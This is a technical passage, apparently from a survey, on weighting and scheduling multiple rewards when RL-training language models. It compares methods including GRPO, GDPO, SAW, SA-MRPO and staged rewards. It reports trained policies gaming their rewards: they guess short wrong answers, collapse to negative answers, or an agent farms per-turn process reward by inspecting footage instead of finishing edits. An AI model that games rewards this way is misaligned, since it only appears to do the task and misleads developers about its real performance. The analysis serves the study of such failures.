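In the runs with the 4,000-token limit, the policy learned the length reward first. But formal requirements such as length and layout are not always the easy part, as the tool-calling task shows. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the equally weighted sum of correctness and format, correctness rose steeply and levelled off around step 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise, improved only after correctness had largely saturated, and plateaued much later.

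The design of the two rewards may explain the order. The correctness reward gave partial credit, so almost any improvement raised it, whereas the format reward gave no credit for getting close. The correctness reward also had a wider range and therefore more influence on the summed reward, so the order may be due as much to scale as to difficulty. On the summarization task, where both rewards ranged from 0 to 10, neither saturated early.

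Learning one reward first did little harm in the tool-calling run, because a correct call can also have the right format. In the two-reward model, this corresponds to a compatibility close to 1, where the auxiliary-favouring behaviour has almost no lead. The mathematics runs were riskier because the quickest way to shorten an answer is to leave out the working.

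## Choosing the weights and adapting them during training

Giving an easier reward a low weight does not always protect correctness in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation after applying the weights. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, a short wrong answer receives a ninth of the reward of a long correct one, but on hard problems the division can cancel the weight altogether.

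### How normalization erases a weight

Suppose that no rollout in a group of four is correct and one is short. If the brevity weight is w, the rewards are w, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25w and a standard deviation of 0.433w. The advantage of the short answer is

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

The w cancels, so a brevity weight of 0.1 gives the short wrong answer exactly the same advantage as a weight of 1. A lone correct solution among wrong ones would get no more. If one of the other rollouts is correct and earns 0.9, however, the short wrong answer gets about −0.40. Its advantage under the different methods is:

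| Method, with weights for correctness and brevity | No rollout correct | One other rollout correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 and 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| GRPO, 0.9 and 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.40 |
| Dr. GRPO, 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.08 | −0.15 |
| Separate normalization, 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.17 | −0.35 |

Dr. GRPO preserves the weight because it does not divide by the standard deviation. Separate normalization preserves it by applying the weight after the division. (GDPO then rescales the advantages, but by the same factor for the whole batch.)

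The problem is worst on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout, compared with 17% for a problem it solves 20% of the time. The weight also has no effect in groups where every rollout is correct, but there the brevity reward only favors short correct answers over long ones, as the developer intended. Discarding every group without a correct answer, as DAPO does, removes the harmful case if the filter checks correctness and not the total reward.

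### Two sweeps of fixed weights

In their mathematics runs with the 4,000-token limit, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a correctness weight of 1 and length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Lowering it to 0.25 clearly raised this share on AIME under both methods, but on the easier MATH benchmark the share rose only under GDPO.

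The GDPO paper concludes that a policy often maximizes a much easier reward regardless of the weights. Erased weights can't fully explain this, because GDPO preserves them. A simpler explanation is that when the length reward is yes-or-no, its weight w matters only by being above or below a threshold. Suppose the policy solves a problem 60% of the time with a long response and 50% of the time with one within the length limit. The long response earns 0.6 on average and the short one earns 0.5 + w, so the short one earns more whenever w is above 0.1. All four tested weights are above 0.1, so they would have the same effect on this problem. A lower weight changes behaviour only where shortening the response lowers accuracy by more than that weight, which probably happens more often on AIME than on MATH.

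Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on correctness and the reward for negative answers, with weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the negative-answer reward. Every run collapsed to nearly 100% negative answers and only 2% to 3% correct ones, though lower weights delayed the collapse. Training on correctness alone gave 31% correct answers.

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did work on Qwen3-4B with the same two rewards. Its pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, and 4.1% of its answers were negative. The weights may have worked because the larger model solves more problems; after training on correctness alone, it was right on 50% of first attempts. But when the same model was trained with the brevity reward at the same weights, its pass@4 was 0.213 and its responses were nine tokens long, so a weight that is safe for one auxiliary reward may not be safe for another.

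### How low the weight has to be

In Li and colleagues' two-reward model, treating the rewards equally always ends in guessing, but unequal weights can prevent this. With weights w_P for the primary reward and w_A for the auxiliary one, solving earns more on average than guessing if

w_P / w_A > 1 / ρ

where ρ is the primary success rate. At a success rate of 50%, correctness needs more than twice the weight of brevity, and at 5% it needs more than twenty times the weight. Dr. GRPO follows this threshold exactly. GRPO roughly follows it when the two rewards are sometimes compatible. With a compatibility of 0.1 and a starting policy that solves far more often than it guesses, the required ratios were about 1.1, 1.3, 2.0 and 3.9 for success rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

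If no response can earn both rewards, GRPO's threshold also depends on the starting policy. The table shows the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, at which training still produces a policy that solves the task.

| Primary success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% solving and 5% guessing | GRPO, starting with 10% solving and 60% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
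| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none |

"None" means that guessing won even with an auxiliary weight of one thousandth of the primary weight. At success rates of 0.2 or below, this also happened from the mostly solving start. The weight is erased in groups without a correct answer, and these groups become more common as the success rate falls. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so under GRPO a single weight may be safe for some prompts and useless for others.

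Dr. GRPO does better in this model. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy ends up guessing only on problems that it solves less than one time in nine. But Li and colleagues trained language models with Dr. GRPO only at equal weights, so their experiments do not show whether it would make low weights reliable in practice.

### Moving weight to what the policy has yet to learn

A fixed weight stays the same even after the policy has mastered the reward it applies to. A planned schedule can change the weights, but the developer has to predict when each reward will saturate. Adaptive methods remove the need for that prediction by recomputing the weights during training.

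SAW, the method from He and colleagues, measures how much each reward varies relative to its average. Over a whole batch, it computes the coefficient of variation and gives each component its share of the total:

CVₖ = σₖ / μₖ

wₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + … + CVₙ)

For a yes-or-no reward that the policy earns with probability p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It falls from 4.4 at p = 5% to 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%, so a reward loses weight as the policy learns to earn it. SAW can apply these weights to the raw rewards under GRPO or to the normalized ones under GDPO. To set priorities, the developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed weights.

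SA-MRPO, the method from *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, uses the remaining headroom, meaning the distance between a reward's average and its maximum. It normalizes the rewards separately and replaces each weight wₖ with

wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ

where sₖ is the batch average on a scale from 0 (the reward's minimum) to 1 (its maximum). The exponent γ sets how strongly saturation counts, and γ = 0 gives GDPO. With γ = 0.75, a format reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 11% of its weight, and a correctness reward at 40% keeps 68%.

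He and colleagues' example of a nearly saturated reward shows the effect of both methods. The saturated component gave four rollouts scores of 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, and the component still being learned gave them 0.50, 0, 0 and 0. Treating this group as the whole batch, and scaling each pair of weights to add up to 1, gives:

| Rule | Weight on saturated component | Weight on new component | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollouts 3 and 4 |
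|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.16 | +0.42 | −0.29 |
| SAW | 0.02 | 0.98 | +1.67 | −0.54 | −0.57 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1.40 | −0.37 | −0.52 |

Both rules put rollout 1, the only one to make progress, clearly first. They also turn rollout 2's advantage negative. *Learn What's Left* gives the exponent at which such a reversal happens. If a rollout is above average on the saturated reward and below average on the other, and χ > 1 is the ratio of its weighted advantages on the two, the sign changes at

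γ* = ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁)

where b₁ is the headroom of the saturated reward and b₂ that of the other. For rollout 2, χ is 1.41/0.58 = 2.45 and the headrooms are 0.05 and 0.875, so any exponent above 0.31 reverses the sign.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) sets the weights from the gradients of the separate objectives. In training Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the weight on conciseness quickly settled at about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. The paper's explanation is that conciseness is quick to learn. The method produced better trade-offs between the objectives than the fixed weights tested, under both GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE. But computing separate gradients takes a lot of computation for large models, so He and colleagues use only means and standard deviations.

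SAW's gains are small. On the tool-calling benchmark, it raised the accuracy of the 1.5B and 3B models by 1.0 and 0.1 points over GRPO, and by 0.2 and 1.0 points over GDPO. It also beat a gradient-based method in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Each figure averages four evaluations of the trained model, so differences this small could come from variation between training runs. The effect is clearer in the training curves, where the format reward, which was slower to learn, saturated sooner with SAW, while correctness improved at about the same speed as without it.

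*Learn What's Left* reports larger gains for SA-MRPO. In mathematics runs with two or three rewards, it beat GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the largest gain raised a 7B model's AIME score from 11.5% to 16.5%. Each of these results comes from a single training run. In another experiment, with a 7B DeepSeek model, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, but responses also grew from 333 to 459 tokens, so some of the gain probably comes from letting the policy write more. In programming, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but more of its programs crashed or failed to compile on two of those three benchmarks.

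### How these estimates can go wrong

Neither relative spread nor headroom measures how useful a reward is for the task. Before training in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, about 6% of responses were correct and about 1.5% were short. SAW would have started with coefficients of 4.0 for correctness and 8.1 for brevity, giving brevity two thirds of the weight. SA-MRPO would have weighted the two almost equally, because both had nearly all their headroom left. Both rules would have reduced the brevity weight only after the policy had learned to write short answers, which may be too late. When Li and colleagues tried a rule that cut the auxiliary weight to zero within about twenty steps, the policy still collapsed.

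Random errors in a reward can also keep its weight high. Suppose a length check gives the wrong mark 20% of the time. Even if every response meets the limit, the average mark is 0.8, which looks like 20% headroom. With γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO would keep 30% of the weight on a component that now contains only noise, and separate normalization would scale that noise up to full size. *Learn What's Left* tested corrupted length rewards and found the method sensitive to them. SAW would be affected too, because random errors increase the spread.

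Some rewards have headroom that a policy can use only by doing worse at the task. Only about 5% of the problems in Li and colleagues' experiments have negative answers, so a policy that solved every problem would earn the negative-answer reward 5% of the time, leaving 95% headroom. SA-MRPO would keep nearly the full weight on this reward unless the policy also gave negative answers to other problems. *Learn What's Left* acknowledges that the nominal range of a reward may not be reachable, but its formula does not account for this.

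SAW depends on where a reward's scale starts, because its coefficient divides by the mean. The tool-calling correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, so He and colleagues subtract the minimum before computing the coefficient. But quality scores on a scale of 0 to 10 may in practice fall only between 6 and 8. With a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the coefficient is only 0.09, so SAW would treat quality as almost mastered even if the responses could be much better.

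Similarly, a strong gradient shows that the policy can still increase a reward, but the increase may come from exploiting a loophole.

### Whether a wide spread is a good sign

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, treat high variance as a sign of a strong learning signal. Their method, also called DVAO, multiplies each separately normalized reward by

wₖσₖ / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

This seems to contradict the translation experiment of Ichihara and colleagues, in which the reward with the wider spread led Llama to stop writing Japanese. In fact, DVAO largely undoes the separate normalization. The normalized reward is (rₖ − μₖ)/σₖ, so multiplying by σₖ cancels the division:

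A = [w₁(r₁ − μ₁) + … + wₙ(rₙ − μₙ)] / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

DVAO's advantage has the same numerator as GRPO's, which adds the rewards first. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which can't exceed DVAO's denominator, so DVAO's advantage is GRPO's multiplied by a factor of at most 1. The factor is 1 if the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 for two uncorrelated rewards with equal weighted spread, and lower if they conflict. Within a group, DVAO ranks the rollouts as GRPO does, but it makes smaller updates on prompts where the rewards conflict. As in GRPO, a reward's weight cancels out when no other reward varies in the group. If only brevity varies in a group of four, a lone short wrong answer still gets an advantage of +1.73.

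On mathematics with a 4,000-token length reward, and on tool calling with a format reward, the average accuracies with equal weights were:

| Training | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Tool calling, 3B | Tool calling, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 47.8% |
| Adding first | 39.0% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| Separate normalization | 38.8% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% | 52.7% | 60.1% |
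| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 63.0% |

DVAO beat adding the rewards first by 1.2 to 5.6 points and followed the length and format rules better. That is a large effect for a change of denominator, though the change could stabilize training by making updates smaller on conflicting prompts. The GDPO results in mathematics make the comparison harder to trust. GDPO differs from separate normalization only in its final rescaling, yet its accuracy was over 25 points lower and well below the untrained models' accuracy, which suggests unstable training. Jiang, Song and colleagues also evaluated only one trained model per method. On the 8B model, training on correctness alone reached 52.6% accuracy, but only 63% of its responses stayed within the length limit, compared with 99.9% for DVAO.

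Whether widely spread rewards should get more weight depends on why the other rewards have a narrow spread. If the policy has already learned a reward, most of the remaining variation in that reward may be noise, and a low weight makes sense. But a reward can also have a narrow spread because its scale gives similar scores to good and bad responses. A low weight then lets the policy keep producing bad responses.

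The Llama translation scores look like the second case. Accuracy and readability had almost the same average, but readability's standard deviation was about three times as large. DVAO would preserve readability's dominance, because it only rescales the result of adding the rewards before normalizing. SAW would give readability about three quarters of the weight, since the coefficients are 0.10 for accuracy and 0.31 for readability. SA-MRPO would weight the two almost equally, because their averages leave similar room for improvement. Equal weights with separate normalization worked well in that experiment. Giving readability more weight because its scores were more spread out would therefore have been a mistake, since accuracy was far from saturated.

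### Leaving out rollouts whose rewards conflict

Separate normalization can give a rollout a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another, which partly cancel when added. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, ignore such rollouts instead of changing the weights. Their strict rule discards a rollout whenever two of its advantages have opposite signs, treating zero as neutral. A softer rule computes

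|w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ| / (|w₁A₁| + … + |wₙAₙ|)

and discards the rollout if this ratio is at or below a chosen threshold. A ratio near 1 means that the rewards agree, and a ratio near 0 means that they almost cancel. The method then multiplies the update for each prompt by the fraction of rollouts it kept, on the grounds that an estimate from fewer rollouts is less reliable.

However, agreement between rewards does not make a rollout useful. In the four answers to the remainder question, the only correct solution was long, so its brevity advantage was negative. The strict rule would discard this solution and the short wrong guess, and keep the two long wrong answers, whose correctness and brevity advantages were both negative. In a group with no correct answer, every rollout has a correctness advantage of zero, so the rule would keep a short guess and reinforce it. The filter could therefore favour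 guessing on hard problems.

The softer rule can also remove the wrong rollout. In He and colleagues' example with the nearly saturated reward, rollout 1 has a ratio of 0.10 and rollout 2 has a ratio of 0.42. A threshold between these values would discard the only rollout that made progress and keep the one that was merely lucky.

Liu, Liu and colleagues report that GD²PO consistently improves on GRPO and GDPO in tool calling and in balancing helpfulness with safety. Later comparisons were less favourable to GD²PO. *GPDPO* (2026) reports average correctness rewards over training steps 151 to 200 of 1.40 for GD²PO, 1.42 for GRPO and 1.63 for the study's own method. That method compares pairs of responses and learns from pairs whose rewards agree on which response is better, so it can still use responses that GD²PO's filter would discard. These figures come from one representative run, so the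 small gap between GD²PO and GRPO is weak evidence that either is better.

### A direct comparison of the methods

*Learn What's Left* compared most of these methods on the same task, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on correctness and a length reward that fell to zero between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations over two or three training runs.

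| Training | Accuracy | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% ± 0.8 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

SA-MRPO is the only method in the table that beats the untrained model, and its lead of 2.1 points is about one standard deviation. But it cuts response length by more than 60% with no apparent loss of accuracy. SAW scores 2.5 points lower than SA-MRPO, a gap too small to rank the two with so few runs. DVAO and GD²PO both score below GDPO, although each beat GDPO in its own study.

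Apart from GRPO, the methods whose responses stayed longer were more accurate, so SAW and SA-MRPO may have done better partly because they put less weight on length. The comparison did not include GDPO with a lower fixed length weight as a control, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from adapting the weights and how much from just lowering the length weight.

An adaptive method still leaves the developer to decide how much accuracy a shorter response is worth. SA-MRPO, for example, has an exponent, γ, to tune. Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899. The study used 0.75 as a compromise for this task, but an exponent of 0.5 gave the best accuracy on a 3B model.

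### Mixing policies instead of rewards

With Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, that decision can wait until after training. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All of these share one language model, and a small set of trainable numbers placed before the response, called a prefix, selects the policy. To choose the next token, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

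z = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋

Here zₖ is the logit from the policy for reward k, z₋ is the logit from the negative policy, and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1. (This γ is unrelated to SA-MRPO's exponent.) The combined policy generates the rollouts, and the policy for each reward trains on them using that reward. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, so it cannot damage the shared model.

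The developer can change the α weights without retraining, for example to reduce the influence of a brevity policy if answers become too short. The drawback is extra computation, because n rewards require n + 1 policies to process every token. The policies can run in parallel with little delay, but memory use and arithmetic still grow with their number.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on two sets of science questions, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA, with rewards for format and accuracy. Their overall score combines format, accuracy and the share of responses that have both. When training DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM beat the best competing method by 17.8 points on this score, but much of that lead came from format. On GPQA, 81.3% of PRISM's responses had the correct format, compared with 26.3% for GDPO, while accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 28.4%.

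PRISM's reported lead on Qwen2.5-1.5B is 8.0 points, based partly on a published GPQA average of 58.45. However, its three GPQA scores, 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, average 47.6. If the individual scores are right, the lead is 2.6 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, the lead is 0.6 points.

Separate policies do not fully separate the rewards, since every positive policy updates the same model. These experiments also do not show whether PRISM would prevent a brevity reward from displacing reasoning, because format conflicts with accuracy much less than brevity does. A policy trained only on brevity could still learn to guess in a few tokens, and any positive α would then mix some of that behaviour into the combined policy.

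## Introducing and withdrawing rewards in stages

Adaptive weights change with the statistics of each batch, but a developer can also plan in advance which rewards count at each point in training. Developers usually do this because a weak policy can learn almost nothing from a reward for the final result alone. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B passes 0.6% of the cases in TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips that must satisfy every constraint. At that rate, only 4.7% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success, and in the rest every advantage is zero. Partial rewards for meeting some of the constraints would give rollouts different rewards in far more groups. But a partial reward that helps a weak policy can later lead a stronger one to collect partial credit instead of finishing the task.

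Staged training takes three forms. Some developers begin with partial rewards and fade them out. Others begin with the primary reward alone and add auxiliary rewards, such as a length penalty, once the policy can do the task. Developers can also order the training tasks from easy to hard, so that even a weak policy can earn the early rewards.

### Fading out turn rewards in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested the first approach by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open multimodal model, to edit film trailers. The agent works with a command line and eight media tools for up to 100 turns. It has four types of task:

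- Content Selection: choose the shots for a stretch of the trailer.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: set where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, and render the result.

Before training, the model averaged 15 to 22 turns on each of the first three types and 87 on Fine Cut. The training set had 716 tasks from 43 films. The test set had 81 tasks from six other films, and each trained model attempted every task four times.

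The outcome reward scores the finished edit between 0 and 1. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every turn three times, giving +1 for verified progress, 0 for routine operations and −1 for errors or persistent repetition. The advantage of a turn is

A = A_out + λA_proc

where A_out is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage. To get A_proc, Zhao and colleagues normalized the turn's average score against the scores at the same turn number in the other rollouts of the group. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then set it, at update u, to

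λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

until it reached zero at update 30. Most of the drop comes early, with λ at 0.36 after one update and 0.06 after five. The average test scores were:

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
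| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Faded process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The 0.46 follows from the overall average and the other three scores.)

With the fixed weight, the model did worse than with the outcome reward alone on everything except Fine Cut. Its Content Selection score of 0.482 is barely above the 0.478 that an agent would get by selecting every shot. The main problem was that it often ran out of turns or tokens before finishing. This happened in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

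Zhao and colleagues suggest that the policy overused habits that had helped it earlier, such as inspecting footage. The scoring rules may have encouraged this. A turn that inspects new footage can earn +1, but a turn that only saves a valid file earns 0. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight rollouts inspect something new and the eighth saves its answer. The normalized process scores are +0.35 for each of the seven and −2.47 for the eighth, so with λ = 0.5 the advantage of the turn that completes the task falls by 1.24. The repetition penalty did little to discourage excessive inspection, because it applied only when a rollout ran the same shell command and got the same output three turns in a row.

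Fading the process reward raised the overall score to 0.447, 0.034 above outcome-only training. Fine Cut accounts for 88% of that lead. On the three shorter types, the two methods were nearly level, with averages of 0.568 and 0.559. Fine Cut may have gained more because long rollouts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward does not separate. Zhao and colleagues measured this mixture on a scale where 1 means equally many good and bad turns. The untrained model's rollouts scored 0.65 on Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the other types. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the mixture caused the difference in results.

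The Fine Cut gain also depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgment, which determines the whole score for that task. The process judge is a different model, but the two could favor similar outputs. A program scores Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, where fading changed the results by −0.017 and +0.052, respectively, relative to outcome-only training.

Zhao and colleagues chose the fading window, from update 20 to 30, after seeing the fixed run fail, so the experiment does not show that a schedule chosen beforehand would have worked. They started the faded run from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, which makes the comparison between the two fairly clean, but each method had only one training run. The experiment is better evidence for a way to repair a run than for a schedule. If the outcome reward falls while the process reward rises, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint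 and continue without the process reward.

### When partial credit can stay

In Planner-R1, the partial rewards did much less harm. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 180 TravelPlanner requests. A plan has to satisfy the user's explicit constraints, such as travel dates, and unstated common-sense ones, such as not being on two trains at once. The reward has five weights:

r = s(w₁c + w₂h + w₃C + w₄H + w₅P)

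Here s is 1 if the plan has the required structure and 0 otherwise, and c and h are the shares of common-sense and user constraints that the plan satisfies. C is 1 if the plan satisfies all the common-sense constraints, H is 1 if it satisfies all the user constraints, and P is 1 if it satisfies all the constraints of both kinds.

Stage 1 sets all five weights to 1. Stage 2 drops the partial shares and pays only for C, H and P. Stage 3 pays only for P, which is the benchmark's own measure of success. The staged runs spent 100, 300 and 100 steps in the three stages for the 8B model, and 50, 350 and 100 steps for the 32B model. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also trained models for 500 steps on each stage's reward alone. The share of test plans that passed, averaged over five runs, was:

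| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 throughout | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Stage 2 throughout | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Stage 3 throughout | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| All three in sequence | 27.1% | 47.0% |

The smaller model needed the partial credit. All five of its runs with only the final reward collapsed, as did three of the five with the stage 2 reward. Starting with partial credit and later withdrawing it gave better average results than either of these rewards, but keeping it throughout was better still. The staged average is uncertain (95% confidence interval ±12.6 points). For the larger model, the differences are too small to rank the rewards. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the schedule brought no measurable benefit.

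Partial credit also did not seem to hold the models back later. With much longer training on the stage 1 reward, the 8B model peaked at 56.4% and the 32B model at 56.9%. This is probably because the reward depends only on the finished plan, so an agent that keeps gathering information without delivering a plan earns nothing. In the video-editing runs, by contrast, each inspection could earn process reward even if the agent never finished. Rewarding only consecutive correct steps removes a similar incentive to collect credit without completing the chain.

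Zhu and colleagues say that all their weightings have the same optimal policy. That is true if a policy can satisfy every constraint, because a perfect plan earns the maximum at every stage. The ranking of imperfect policies, however, can change with the weighting. A policy that always satisfies 90% of the constraints in each category, but never all of them, would earn 1.8 under stage 1 and nothing under stage 3. One that produces a perfect plan 30% of the time and an invalid plan otherwise would earn 1.5 under stage 1 and 0.3 under stage 3. A policy that keeps producing nearly complete plans could therefore still benefit from losing its partial credit.

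Developers have also used stages to teach models to search for information. In an early 2025 scheme, the first stage rewarded the model for using a search system, whether or not its final answer was right, and later training focused on the answers. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) first rewards retrieval recall (how much of the needed information the searches find), then switches to an outcome reward. The method is meant to correct redundant and malformed searches that make answers less accurate.

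The two starting rewards need different timing. A policy can quickly learn to search every time, and from then on a reward for searching doesn't show which searches are useful. Recall stays informative for longer, but an extra search never lowers it, so rewarding recall alone gives the agent no reason to stop searching. During the later outcome stage, the agent has to learn when to answer.

### Adding a length penalty or other constraints late

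A length penalty has the opposite problem from partial credit, because it can do the most harm at the beginning, when the policy rarely succeeds. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a reasoning model of that name, describe a penalty that compares the lengths of responses to the same problem. For response i they compute

ℓᵢ = 0.5 − (lengthᵢ − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

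which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives ℓᵢ. A wrong response receives ℓᵢ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0. They found that this slowed learning at the start, so they first trained without it and then applied it at a constant strength for the rest of training.

The four responses to the remainder question show why timing still matters with this formula. The correct solution, at 205 tokens, gets a length reward of −0.13, and the wrong answers of 320, 8 and 260 tokens get −0.50, 0 and −0.31. Adding 1 for correctness puts the solution first. If it had been wrong, the eight-token guess would have had the highest reward in the group. The formula never rewards a wrong answer for being short, but it penalizes longer ones, so subtracting the group's mean would give the guess a positive advantage. Groups without a correct answer become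 rarer as the policy improves. At a success rate of 50%, they make up only 0.4% of groups of eight.

Robotics researchers had for years rewarded the main task first and given other objectives more weight later. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to work such as that of Hwangbo and colleagues (2019), who first trained a legged robot mainly to move and then gradually raised the weight of other cost terms. In 2022, Leyendecker and colleagues raised the weights of constraints in robotic assembly as the robot became more successful. But Pathare and colleagues found a three-stage version largely ineffective.

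A penalty for effort can teach a robot to stand still, much as a brevity reward can teach a language model to guess. Freitag and colleagues studied this on 15 simulated control tasks by adding a penalty for large actions. The full reward was

r = r_b + w_c r_c

where r_b rewards the task, r_c is the penalty and w_c is its weight. Some policies trained on the full reward from the start kept their actions small and never learned the task. Training on r_b first and then on the full reward prevented this in many cases, and the advantage grew with w_c. It made little difference for balancing a pole, where small actions already help, or for tasks that the robot could not learn even without the penalty.

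The same pattern appeared with a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while driving smoothly, keeping to a set speed and following a planned path. With the curriculum, the robot learned to reach the goal more reliably, particularly when these constraints had high weights, and it satisfied them about as well as it did without the curriculum.

A late start does not make every weight safe. Consistent with this, Freitag and colleagues report as a limitation that some policies that had learned the task in the first phase became worse at it in the second. In Li and colleagues' two-reward model, equal weights lead to guessing whatever the starting policy, so introducing the brevity reward late would only delay the guessing. A delay can help more with unequal weights. Under Dr. GRPO, the largest safe weight for brevity is proportional to the success rate, so it triples if that rate rises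 from 30% to 90% before brevity starts to count.

### Ordering the tasks from easy to hard

A developer can provide an early signal without a temporary reward by starting with easier tasks. Feng, Tuo and colleagues (2025) did this in *RewardMap* for questions about public transport maps. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on yes/no questions, then counting, then route planning, and shuffled the questions within each stage. They also tested a more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for correct stops, lines and transfers, and weighted harder questions more heavily.

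Their ablation separates the effects of the extra tasks, their order and the reward. Scores are accuracies weighted by difficulty:

| Training tasks | Detailed reward | Routes, short questions | Routes, long questions | Yes/no and counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | No | 26.2% | 26.0% | 44.6% |
| Routes only | Yes | 29.1% | 30.0% | 45.2% |
| All, mixed | No | 29.5% | 29.5% | 67.6% |
| All, mixed | Yes | 30.6% | 30.4% | 71.1% |
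| All, in stages | No | 30.6% | 31.5% | 73.1% |
| All, in stages | Yes | 31.5% | 31.8% | 74.3% |

On route planning, adding the easier questions raised accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 points, while putting them in order added only another 1.1 to 2.0. The detailed reward raised accuracy by 2.9 and 3.9 points when the model trained only on routes, but by about one point when it also trained on the easier questions. Easier tasks and partial credit therefore seem partly interchangeable as ways to give the policy something to learn from. A version with coarser stages scored 29.6% and 30.2% on routes, almost the same as mixed training. Differences this small could change in another run, so the table is stronger evidence for adding easy tasks than for any particular order.

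Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, change the answer format and the reward together. Their models start with yes/no questions, move to multiple choice and end with open-ended answers. When several options are correct, a model earns 1 for selecting all of them and 0.2 for selecting only some of them and no wrong ones. In the open-ended stage, classification answers earn credit based on how much the predicted categories overlap with the correct ones.

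Yes/no questions give GRPO differing rewards to compare from the start of training. If a policy guesses at random, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will be entirely right or entirely wrong. But half of all random guesses earn the full reward regardless of the reasoning before them, so this frequent signal is not especially accurate. An easy task helps most if the policy can sometimes solve it using the skill that the harder task needs.

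### What decides the moment to switch

Planner-R1 switched rewards at preset steps, and Zhao and colleagues chose their window based on a failed run. Freitag and colleagues automated the timing of the switch. Their algorithms train an extra network, the critic, to predict how much reward an action will lead to. Training moved to the full reward after the policy had spent 20,000 steps choosing actions that the critic rated highly enough. On three tasks, this worked at least as well as switching after an eighth, a third or half of training. Every version with a switch beat training without one, and on one of the three tasks the exact timing hardly mattered.

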